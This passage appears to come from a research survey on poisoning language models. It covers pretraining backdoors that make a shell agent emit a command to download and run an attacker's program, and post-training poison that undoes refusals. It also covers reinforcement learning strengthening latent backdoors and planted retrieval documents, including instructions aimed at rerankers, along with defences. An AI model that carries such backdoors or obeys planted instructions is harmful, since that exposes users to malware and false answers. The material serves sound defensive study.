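An agent that runs an attacker's program can do much more damage than a chatbot that writes gibberish. Hu and colleagues traced the agent's behaviour from the pretraining corpus to a finished command-line agent. They trained each of their three models on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1% in the main experiments.

The researchers post-trained the models in three steps, all on clean data. They first fine-tuned the models on about 150,000 examples of shell commands, general questions and safe answers. They then applied DPO with about 9,400 pairs of answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks that a program could check. After each step, they gave the models about 1,000 new prompts containing the trigger and sampled 32 responses to each.

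The experiments used two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger was a run of characters that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, and the ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name.

The table gives two measures of success, averaged over three training runs of the model with 4 billion parameters. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses contained the command to download and run the attacker's program. Pass@1 is the share of all responses that contained the command, which is the chance of success on a single try.

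| After | Ordinary string, Pass@32 | Ordinary string, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor appear in the model's output. A freshly pretrained model has not learned the chat format of the test prompts and seldom answers them with a command of any kind. Once fine-tuning has trained it to do so, the association it learned in pretraining can affect its answers. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the rare-string backdoor.

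Pass@32 is a suitable measure when an attacker gets many chances and needs only one success, but it can make a weak backdoor look strong. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²) would succeed at least once in 32 tries. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a few prompts. On the prompts where the rare string worked at all, it worked on about one try in six.

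In the control tests, the behaviour depended on both the poison and the trigger. On 300 ordinary shell requests, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command after any post-training step. On the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed or replaced, they produced it in at most 0.06% of responses. Models trained without poison never produced it, even with the trigger present. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on general knowledge and shell tasks, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

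The researchers counted a response as a success if it contained the command, whether or not the command was run. A language model judged 98.5% of the ordinary-string commands and 93.7% of the rare-string commands in a sample to be usable as written. A real agent may work in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, or ask a person before it runs downloaded code. Either precaution could stop the attack even after the model has produced the command.

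### Stated rules and demonstrations

The agents in the table learned from documents that stated the attacker's rule in prose, as if describing normal system behaviour. Hu and colleagues also trained models on demonstrations, sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule. With the ordinary-string trigger, the final Pass@32 rate at 4 billion parameters was 92.7% for stated rules and 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

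Their explanation is that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, while a stated rule teaches something closer to a fact. Clean post-training contains many examples of how to respond to shell requests, so it can replace a bad habit. But it rarely mentions the false fact, so the fact goes uncorrected and the model can still use it in a new format. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a fine-tuning study that taught models false facts through synthetic documents, fits this account. It found that clear and consistent statements mattered much more than realistic-looking documents.

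It is less clear that the effect of demonstrations faded, because their success rate was already close to zero straight after pretraining and fine-tuning raised it slightly at the largest model size. The models may never have learned to apply the demonstrations beyond the formats they saw in training. Demonstrations can also have lasting effects. Zhang and colleagues used them for all four of their objectives, and three survived.

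### How the trigger reaches the model

After poisoning the training data, an attacker who uses a rare-string trigger must also place that string where the agent will read it, much as in an indirect prompt injection. In the agent tests, the string arrived inside a support ticket, chat message or log extract attached to an unrelated task. Such a trigger lets the attacker control when and where the backdoor activates.

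When the trigger is an ordinary string, the victim can supply it. A user at the targeted company might mention one of the company's file paths in a routine request, so the attacker doesn't need access to that user's machine. The backdoor worked about as well on paths that had never appeared in the poison (92.0% after fine-tuning) as on those that had (92.2%), so the model had learned the general pattern. A defender can't just delete file paths from requests, because the agent needs them.

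*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a trigger made of several common technical words that people in one field tend to use together. The words can appear anywhere in the request, so users may set off the backdoor through normal questions. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. In the fine-tuning case, a company could activate the backdoor by adapting the model to its own needs.

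The number of incidents depends on how often the trigger occurs as well as on the attack success rate. Suppose an agent handles a million requests a day and 100 of them contain the trigger. At the Pass@1 rates above, the ordinary string would produce about 51 malicious commands a day and the rare one about two. In practice, the rare string would occur far less often unless the attacker kept planting it. A very common trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because it would probably appear in the developer's tests and in clean training data, where normal responses to it would weaken the backdoor.

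### A brand preference that faded

A general preference needs no trigger, but clean training may have more opportunities to correct it. Graf and colleagues planted such a preference in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison was a set of short questions and answers that favoured one of two competing brands, and they repeated the experiment with carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and vaccine producers. They trained each model on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter, then fine-tuned it on clean chat and safety data.

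To measure the preference, they gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except that the brand names were swapped, and counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand. The table compares models trained at a poison rate of 0.1% with clean models of the same size.

| Parameters | Increase before fine-tuning (points) | Increase after fine-tuning (points) | Share retained |
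|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All the models learned the preference about equally well, but the two largest lost most of it in fine-tuning. Their remaining increases are small enough to be noise, because each score is based on only 20 test comparisons per pair of brands.

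The poison in this table labelled its speakers as user and assistant, which real comments seldom do. When the researchers removed the labels, the largest model's preference for the brand rose by 18.2 points in pretraining, but after fine-tuning it was 0.3 points below the clean model's. Getting planted comments of this kind into the corpus may therefore be easier than influencing the finished assistant with them. The researchers did not test whether the models recommended the brand when generating their own answers.

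Even at a poison rate of 0.001%, the largest model's preference rose by 11.2 points before fine-tuning. The toy model in the previous section would predict almost no effect, because it counts every clean example as evidence against the preference. Most web pages contain nothing about which of two carmakers is better, so the poison probably made up a much larger share of the relevant text.

### Why size may help one behaviour and hurt another

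In the agent experiments, success rose with model size. After all post-training, the ordinary-string trigger had a Pass@1 rate of 0.7% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 10.9% at 1.7 billion and 50.9% at 4 billion. The brand preference, however, survived best in the smallest model.

Larger models may learn more from each training example, clean or poisoned. If so, a larger model would be better at remembering a rare link between a trigger and a command, and clean post-training would contain almost nothing to contradict that link. It would also learn a balanced tone more readily from clean chat data, which affects how it compares two brands. No experiment has tested this hypothesis directly.

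Several differences between the studies could produce the same pattern. The agent has to write a working command, which a small model may be unable to do even if it has retained the rule, whereas a slight preference for a brand takes no skill. Graf and colleagues also used only 40 short examples per pair of brands, repeated many times, while the agent poison covered thousands of topics, and varied poison may survive later training better. The two ranges of model size also barely overlap. Training the same models on both behaviours would help distinguish between some of these explanations.

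Other evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt theft but saw no clear trend for their other objectives, including product preferences. *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of indirect pretraining poison, found the strongest effect in its largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Attacks using ten poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set succeeded 39% of the time on average, with no consistent relation to model size.

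### Half a million poisoned tokens

Hu and colleagues still saw the behaviour in a finished agent at poison rates as low as 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with a similar number of tokens, in 250 documents. In Hu and colleagues' agent, however, the Pass@32 rate was only 1.4% and the Pass@1 rate was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 responses.

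The comparison shows that the number of poisoned tokens alone does not predict success, but not which of the other differences between the experiments mattered. One difference is that only the agents went through clean post-training. That probably does not explain the gap by itself, because the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had earlier planted with about a million poisoned tokens survived fine-tuning and DPO.

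The 1.4% comes from a single, rather erratic set of runs, so it does not establish a minimum. The failed agent runs with 250 documents do not contradict the gibberish result, because those documents were short, totalling only about 50,000 tokens.

### Two weak attacks with one trigger

Attackers can also poison post-training data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data, the preference data, or both, so that models would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

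Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught the models to refuse, or about 90 examples, produced an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to almost zero in every model, so a developer might reasonably have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

The table shows what happened in the smallest model when the preference data for DPO could contain poison too.

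| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Splitting the poison helped, but the attack on the preference data was already dangerous by itself. (The percentages refer to two different datasets, so adding them does not give a number of examples.)

The combination mattered more when the developer used PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a reward model scores the answers. Poisoning either the fine-tuning data or 5% of the preference pairs used to build the reward model had almost no effect alone. Doing both brought back the harmful behaviour in the three larger models, but not in the smallest. Clean PPO had evidently not fully removed the backdoor from fine-tuning, and a poisoned reward model could restore it. Multiplying the success rates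 of the separate attacks would have given a figure near zero.

The two attacks succeeded together when they used the same trigger, so the result applies to one attacker with access to both datasets or two who coordinate. When each attack had its own trigger and a prompt included both, the later poison largely determined the response. Two independent attackers who poisoned the same model would probably not help each other much. A round of DPO on clean data between fine-tuning and PPO also prevented the revival.

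### When clean training rewards the backdoor

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor even when its own data are clean. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to send users' questions to an attacker-controlled server, which returned correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of tests. But contacting it made a reward more likely, so the training reinforced the behaviour.

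In the version without a trigger, Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps but did so almost every time by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a contact rate of about 98%. On new kinds of question, the rates were about 20% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a trigger made the behaviour more selective. Claude Haiku 4.5 then contacted the server on about 73% of new questions with the trigger and 7% without it.

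The server could also influence what a model said when the server was not in use. When the server's answers included a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B's mentions of that brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%. The attempt failed with Claude Haiku 4.5 because it refused to copy the recommendation, but it kept sending questions to the server.

This attack requires that the training environment allow internet access, that the server stay available, and that its answers be better than the model's own. In these tests the server held the correct answers to all the training and test questions. The initial habit must also be strong enough, because a model trained with a lower poison rate never developed it. The researchers don't expect reinforcement learning to strengthen a behaviour unrelated to the reward, which is consistent with the small changes it made to the other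 agents' backdoors. Still, an audit before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong with either model.

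## How a planted document reaches the language model in a retrieval system

A planted web page can affect a trained model only after a developer has crawled it, filtered it and trained on it, which usually takes months. A retrieval system can use the page as soon as it is in the index, without anyone retraining the model. If a company's assistant copies the shared folders every night, a new file is available the next morning. A search engine may revisit a busy site within hours and an obscure one only after several weeks.

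Retrieval attacks also need far fewer documents than pretraining attacks, because a single one may be enough to change an answer. The attacker can often ask the system the target question, see whether the document worked, and revise it, whereas someone who poisons pretraining data gets one attempt per training run.

Each planted document usually works for only one question or a few related ones, so an attacker needs many documents to distort a whole subject. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that need fewer documents because they optimise a small set of texts for many questions at once.

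### Who can write to the index

| Index | Who can add text | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone who can publish a page | A crawler must find the page, which then competes with every other page on the subject |
| Public wiki | Almost anyone, on most articles | Volunteers revert most bad edits, often within minutes |
| Online shop | Sellers, in their own listings | The shop's rules and rival listings |
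| Company files | Staff, and outsiders whose emails or support tickets the system indexes | Access permissions |

Online shops are the easiest to poison, because sellers are supposed to write the text that the system retrieves. A live index of a wiki is harder to poison for long than a static dump, because a bad edit disappears from the index at the next refresh after an editor removes it. Company files are the hardest for a stranger to reach, but a false file placed among them may have little competition, since only two or three documents may deal with a given internal question.

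Fluently written poisoned documents may get past human reviewers. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) had ten people with experience in language research rate 600 documents. They flagged as suspicious 14.7% of the documents from Qian's attack, 7.3% of ordinary documents and 56.7% of those from PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack by Zou and colleagues. With 150 documents of each type, the gap between 14.7% and 7.3% could be due to chance. The raters judged how plausible a passage looked without checking its facts, so a wiki editor who knows the subject might catch more.

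Researchers have paid little attention to defending the knowledge base against planted content. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that begin by planting content there, but only four of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on that stage. Two of those four trace a bad answer to its source after the system has given it.

### From the index to the prompt

Once a document is in the index, attribution depends on one or two rankings. The two main types of retriever are keyword and dense. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever compares the embeddings of the question and the document. Both types can search millions of texts quickly, partly because the system can process the documents in advance.

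A reranker is slower than the retriever because it reads the question and a document together, so the system runs it only on the retriever's best candidates. Some rerankers are small models that output a relevance score. Others are general language models that receive all the candidates and put them in order. The system then gives only the top few documents to the generator.

In this invented example, a user asks when a museum opened. The retriever keeps five documents, and the reranker passes two of them to the generator.

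| Document | Retriever score | Reranker score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page that repeats the question and gives a false date | 0.92 | 0.41 | Cut by the reranker |
| Museum's history page | 0.84 | 0.95 | Passed on |
| Newspaper report of the opening | 0.79 | 0.88 | Passed on |
| Visitor guide | 0.77 | 0.52 | Cut by the reranker |
| Article about the street | 0.71 | 0.20 | Cut by the reranker |

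The retriever ranks the planted page first because it repeats the question. The reranker gives more weight to how well the rest of the page answers the question and moves the planted page down to fourth. The system passes only the top two documents to the generator, so the generator never receives the false date. Without a reranker, the planted page would have been the first document in the prompt. It would also have been included if the system had passed on four documents.

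### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues set out two conditions for a successful attack. The system must retrieve the planted text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the generator must give the attacker's answer when it has that text (the generation condition). Their 97% success rate came from a system without a reranker, and the attacker knew each question in advance.

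Later researchers measured lower success rates for PoisonedRAG on the same dataset, Natural Questions, under other conditions. Qian allowed one planted document per question and counted a success only if a judge model found that the answer endorsed the false claim. Under those conditions, the attack succeeded 48.2% of the time. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, kept the original five texts per question and measured 72.6% without a reranker and 34.8% with one. These tests also used different generators, so the reranker explains only the drop from 72.6% to 34.8%.

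### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, followed attacked documents through a complete retrieval system. The system used a collection of Amazon products to answer shopping queries. A retriever chose ten products, the language model Qwen3-8B reranked them and passed on five, and the same model then recommended three. The attacker was a seller who could edit one product's text and wanted the system to recommend that product.

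The researchers recorded three outcomes for each attacked product, each equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure:

- S_r = 1 if the product is among the retriever's ten.
- E = 1 if it is among the reranker's five.
- S_g = 1 if it is among the three recommendations.

The outcomes are nested. A product can't be recommended unless it reached the generator, and it can't reach the generator unless the retriever chose it:

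S_g = 1 ⟹ E = 1 ⟹ S_r = 1

The researchers tested each of seven attacks on 800 targets. They used 200 queries for each of two retrievers and two starting places for the attacked product, sixth and tenth in the reranked list. Only the top five products reached the generator, so an unedited product in either place would not have. The table shows results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers. For the last column, the researchers skipped the retriever and reranker and gave the ten products directly to the generator.

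| Attack | Retrieved | Reached the generator | Recommended | Recommended when given directly to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to the ranking model | 59% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| Text in the style of a review, written by a language model | 92% | 61% | 47% | 30% |
| Text in the style of reasoned advice, written by a language model | 95% | 68% | 54% | 31% |
| Instruction refined by a language model (TAP) | 88% | 43% | 40% | 78% |
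| Strings found with gradients (average of three attacks) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

About 80% of the attacked products survived retrieval, averaged over all seven attacks. For products that started in sixth place, the figure was 88.5%.

Dividing each column by the one before it gives the conditional probabilities in the three-stage formula. TAP's text was retrieved 88% of the time, reached the generator in 49% of those cases, and once there led to a recommendation 94% of the time. It failed most often at the reranker. The rates for the text written as reasoned advice were more even, at 95%, 71% and 79%, and that text succeeded more often overall.

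Each gradient-based attack ended at 2% or less. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the earlier stages, since the retriever dropped about a quarter of these products and the reranker placed most of the others too low. But the attacks hardly worked even when the generator received the products directly, so the earlier stages can't fully explain the low rates.

The researchers conclude that earlier tests, which assumed retrieval, greatly overstated the threat, but this is true of only some attacks. For products that started in tenth place, the average success rate was 30% when the researchers guaranteed retrieval and 23% in the full system, where they did not. For products that started in sixth place, it was 33% either way, because the two kinds of persuasive text did better in the full system while the fixed instruction did worse.

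In a separate test with retrieval guaranteed and all ten products passed to the generator, adding the reranker raised the success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Passing only five products lowered the success rate by 4.6 points. The gain may also depend on the starting position, because this reranker favoured products near the end of its input. When the same products, carrying the fixed instruction, were moved from sixth to tenth place, the share that reached the reranker's top three rose from 31% to 66%.

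The study used only one language model, which the researchers chose partly because it is known to be vulnerable. Real shops also rank products by ratings and sales, which a seller can't easily fake.

### When a better rerank score costs retrieval

The fixed instruction shows how an edit can help a product's ranking at one stage and hurt it at another. It tells the ranking model to treat the product as the most relevant, and a language model used as a reranker may follow it. A retriever only measures similarity, so the instruction just adds text irrelevant to the query. When retrieval was guaranteed, this attack moved products from tenth place to about fourth on average, the best result of the seven attacks. In the full system, the retriever dropped 41% of the products.

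A simple calculation shows how this happens in a dense retriever. Suppose the query has the embedding (1, 0), the product text has (0.8, 0.6), and the instruction has (0, 1). The product's cosine similarity to the query is 0.8. If the combined text has the average embedding, (0.4, 0.8), the similarity falls to

0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.45

If the tenth-best rival scores 0.6, the product is no longer retrieved, so the instruction never reaches the reranker. Real encoders do not take exact averages, but irrelevant text still tends to lower the score.

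Adding even relevant text to a document can lower its rank. Qian took the passage that ranked first for each question and added a fluent sentence containing the false answer. The altered passage stayed in the top ten for 38.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% when Qian optimised the passage before adding the sentence.

The text written as reasoned advice had the opposite effect in the shopping tests. It mentioned the query several times, which raised its similarity score and moved some products up at the retrieval stage. Edits of this kind can improve a product's position in both retrieval and reranking, which helps explain why they were the most successful.

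### Rerankers trained on clean data

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small rerankers on ordinary questions and passages, with no examples of attacks, and then tested them. Many planted documents begin with the target question to raise their similarity score. The researchers removed that advantage by adding the question to every candidate before reranking.

The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions, with five planted documents per question. The retriever supplied 100 candidates, and the reranker forwarded five of them.

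| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Claim that the correct answer is out of date | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False text not written for retrieval | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| New attack, no access to the system's models | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, full access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

These results seem to contradict the shopping study, in which the reranker helped most attacks. One reason may be the type of reranker. A general language model can follow an instruction inside a document, whereas a small scoring model has been trained only to estimate relevance. Starting position may matter too. The shopping attacks started near the bottom of the list, so the reranker could move them up. Planted documents that repeat the question tend to start near the top and have more room to move down. Neither study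 tested the other's type of reranker, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

The new attack does well because its documents resemble good answers. A language model writes a focused, confident passage around the false claim. In the version with full access to the reranker, a program then changes about 1% of the characters to raise the passage's score. That attacker knows the reranker's parameters, which is plausible because many systems use public rerankers, but not the retriever, the generator or the rest of the corpus. The attack also transfers fairly well between rerankers. On another dataset, HotpotQA, documents optimised for one reranker succeeded 72.8% of the time against it and 65.8% against another.

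With only one planted document per question, the full-access version succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches. The character changes in the published examples look like conspicuous typing errors that a human reviewer or a spelling check might well notice, although Yang and colleagues call the altered text natural and readable.

### One planted document among millions

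Qian also planted a single document per question and tested how well it ranked in corpora of different sizes. The attacker had full access to the retriever, Contriever, and used its gradients to optimise each document while keeping the text fluent. This took about 15 minutes per document. The main tests did not use a reranker.

In a corpus of 361,000 passages, the planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of the questions and changed the answer for 57.5%. In MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages, the figures were 81.3% and 54.8%. The next table gives the results for a reduced version of the smaller corpus and for versions to which Qian added more Wikipedia passages.

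| Passages in the corpus | Poison rate | In the top ten | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The poison rate fell by a factor of about 200, while the attack success rate fell by less than a third. Each question still had its own planted document, and most of the added passages were about other topics, so they did not compete with it. The poison rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk to any one question. The success rate fell faster than the retrieval rate, perhaps because a larger corpus also contains more accurate passages that contradict the false one.

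The results for five million passages or more come from a sample of 1,500 of the 3,452 questions. Qian assembled these corpora for the experiment, so the 21-million result does not come from the standard Wikipedia benchmark of that size.

Full access to the retriever is a strong assumption. Qian tested the same documents on five retrievers that the attack had not been optimised for, including two commercial ones. The documents reached the top ten 64.7% of the time on average and changed 39.3% of the answers. The attack is therefore weaker, but still dangerous, when the attacker has to guess the retriever.

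### Settings that change the exposure

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 combinations of settings on 100 pairs of similar questions from two datasets. They planted passages that opened with the question and the false answer. None of their systems had a reranker.

The type of retriever most affected whether a poisoned passage was retrieved. A graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents, retrieved poisoned passages 17 percentage points less often than BM25, and a dense retriever did so 4 points less often. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the retrieval rate by 9 points. Whether the system split documents into chunks of 512 or 768 tokens made little difference, but the researchers tested no other lengths.

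Whether keyword search or dense retrieval is safer seems to depend on how the attacker writes the document. Repeating the question's exact words helps most with BM25, a keyword search method, while matching the question's meaning helps with a dense retriever. When Yang and colleagues replaced their dense retriever with BM25, the success rate of their full-access attack on Natural Questions fell from 72.2% to 48.6%. Yin and colleagues found almost no difference between the two types of retriever for most attacks.

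Adding more documents can also help or hinder an attack, depending on the stage. Pereira and colleagues found that passing more documents to the generator gives a low-ranked poisoned document a better chance of being included, whereas giving the reranker more candidates adds competition for the same few places. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 40 to 100, the version of their attack without model access fell from 76.4% to 63.0%.

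Pereira and colleagues added an unpoisoned copy of the same collection as a second database, which lowered the attack success rate by about 4 points. Poisoning the copy as well raised the rate by about 6 points. A second copy is of little use if both copies automatically import the same new files.

### Defences before generation and what they cost

A reranker is the simplest defence to add because many systems already have one. In Qian's tests, a small reranker lowered the attack success rate from 57.5% to 46.8% and added 120 milliseconds per question. Combining it with both keyword and dense search lowered the rate to 41.5%. Optimising documents against the same family of reranker raised the success rate against the reranker alone from 46.8% to 51.2%, but took the attacker 42 minutes per document instead of 15.

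Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, proposed two defences for dense retrievers. RAGPart uses the fact that a fragment of a document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole. It splits each document into N fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the embeddings within every possible group of k fragments. Each grouping produces a separate version of the index. The system searches every version and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

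Suppose a document has five fragments, two of them poisoned, and RAGPart uses groups of three. There are ten possible groups. If a group is harmful whenever it contains any poison, nine of the ten are harmful and the document wins the vote. Averaging is meant to dilute the poison so that a group is harmful only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. For n poisoned fragments, the number of harmful groups is then

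C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n · C(N − n, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Here that is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, so the document loses the vote. The guarantee depends on the assumption that one poisoned fragment in a group is too weak to matter.

RAGMask looks for words that have a suspiciously large effect on the ranking. It retrieves more documents than it needs, then hides one short stretch of each document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch sharply lowers the similarity, RAGMask leaves that stretch hidden. After checking all the documents, it ranks them again.

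RAGPart does most of its computation in advance, but with ten groups per document it compares each question with ten times as many embeddings. RAGMask runs the encoder again for each stretch of text it hides. With 20 candidates of 200 tokens each and stretches of ten tokens, it needs 400 extra runs per question. Both methods need less computation than defences that run a large language model several times for each answer.

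Pathmanathan and colleagues tested two defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, on two datasets with four retrievers, using irrelevant documents that an attacker had altered to make them retrievable. Both defences reduced retrieval of the poisoned documents for every attack tested. RAGPart blocked slightly more of them, while RAGMask kept more of the useful documents. A filter that looks for unnatural text would have missed the more readable attacks. Clean documents had an average perplexity of 143, while poisoned documents with the question added averaged 119, so the poisoned text looked slightly more natural.

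Another defence is to compare the retrieved passages with one another. Yang and colleagues tested TrustRAG, which uses clustering to find poorly supported passages. It reduced the success rate of their full-access attack from 72.2% to 48.0%, but raised the average response time from about 2 seconds to 10. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the success rate only to 63.8%.

A small detector can also check each retrieved document for signs of an attack. Yin and colleagues trained one on documents from 104 shopping queries and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of attacked documents caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With equal numbers of attacked and clean documents, F1 was 97.3% according to the paper's introduction and 96.9% according to its detailed results. In a more realistic mixture, with nine clean documents for each attacked one, F1 was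 81.2% and about 29% of the alarms were false. The training data included examples of all seven attacks, so the test does not show how well the detector would catch a new one. Three detectors used without this extra training almost entirely missed the two most successful attacks.

None of these methods checks whether a document is true. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. It is highly relevant to a question about the capital of France and contains no text added to manipulate the retriever. They argue that a defence at the retrieval stage can't identify such a document as poison, because retrievers measure only how closely a text matches the question.

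## When a retrieved passage changes the answer

Once a false document has passed the retriever and any reranker, the generator is the last part of the system that can keep the error out of the answer. It can compare the document with the other retrieved passages or with what it learned in training. A disagreement between passages is called inter-context conflict, and a disagreement between a passage and what the model learned is called context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also lists intra-memory conflict, in which the model's own knowledge is inconsistent and its answer depends on how the user words the question.

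A model can follow the retrieved passage, keep its own answer, report that the sources disagree, or decline to answer. Following the passage is often correct, because operators add retrieval to supply newer or private information that the model lacks.

### When models follow a false passage

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a one-sentence false statement. In one test, the model saw the statement with the question. In another, it answered first and saw the statement in a later turn. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the model was told that the document might contain errors and that it should use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

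| Model | Sentence shown with the question | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

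The instruction had by far the largest effect on the first three models, which could often recall their own answer but used the document's by default. An operator can't simply adopt this instruction, because it would also make the model ignore correct documents, and the models' own answers were often wrong. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52%.

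Researchers have looked for the parts of a model that settle conflicts between its memory and a retrieved document. Some attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, seemed to favour the document, and others the memory. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, later work found that these heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so disabling one of them is not a dependable defence.

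### Success once the passage has been retrieved

The conditional success rate of a retrieval attack is how often the attacker's answer appears when the planted passage reaches the generator. The end-to-end rate is how often the attacker's answer appears across all targeted questions. Korn (2026) measured both in *Architecture Matters*, using 921 factual questions, one planted passage per question, and GPT-5-mini as the generator.

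A false passage with nothing added to help it rank reached the generator for about 61.5% of the questions. The system gave the attacker's answer to 52.1% of those questions and to 32.8% of all questions. The overall rate is slightly higher than the product of the other two, 32.0%, because the system also gave the attacker's answer to a few questions for which it hadn't retrieved the passage. In those cases, the model's own mistake presumably happened to match the attacker's answer.

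Korn also tested a passage that claimed the correct answer was out of date and opened with the question to help it rank. It reached the generator almost every time, so its conditional and end-to-end rates were both 83.0%. Better retrieval explains about 19 points of the 50-point difference between the two attacks, and more persuasive wording explains about 31. This split assumes the plain passage would have worked equally well on the questions where the retriever missed it.

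Changing the system around the same model made a large difference.

| Design | Correct without poison | Attacker's answer, plain passage (when retrieved) | Attacker's answer, "out of date" passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 92.0% | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| Agent that can search again | 92.4% | 17.1% | 45.9% |
| Debate between ten agents with one passage each | 56.6% | 53.2% | 51.9% |
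| Program that reads about 2,600 passages in parts | 91.5% | 18.9% | 27.0% |

The last design did best against the "out of date" passage, either because it compares passages more carefully or because many clean passages outnumber the false one. Korn's experiment can't separate these explanations. The debating agents often failed to settle on an answer even when no passage was poisoned.

Few answers gave the correct fact and also pointed out the contradiction. In the simplest design, a judge model put 7.5% of answers to the "out of date" attack in this category. The true figure is probably nearer 4%, because human reviewers confirmed only about half of these labels.

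### Removing the planted passages

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, checked more directly whether planted passages cause the wrong answers. They ran the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 queries from Natural Questions, with five planted passages per query and Llama-3-8B as the generator. The attacker's claim appeared in two answers before the poisoning and in 92 afterwards, so 90 answers had changed. When the researchers deleted the planted passages and reran the generator on what was left, 87 of the 90 changed back.

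In 91 of the 92 poisoned cases, at least one planted passage was enough to produce the claim when it was the only planted passage kept. The others were therefore mostly unnecessary for making the generator produce the claim, but they may still have helped by taking places that accurate passages would have filled. With one planted passage per query instead of five, the claim appeared in 64 answers.

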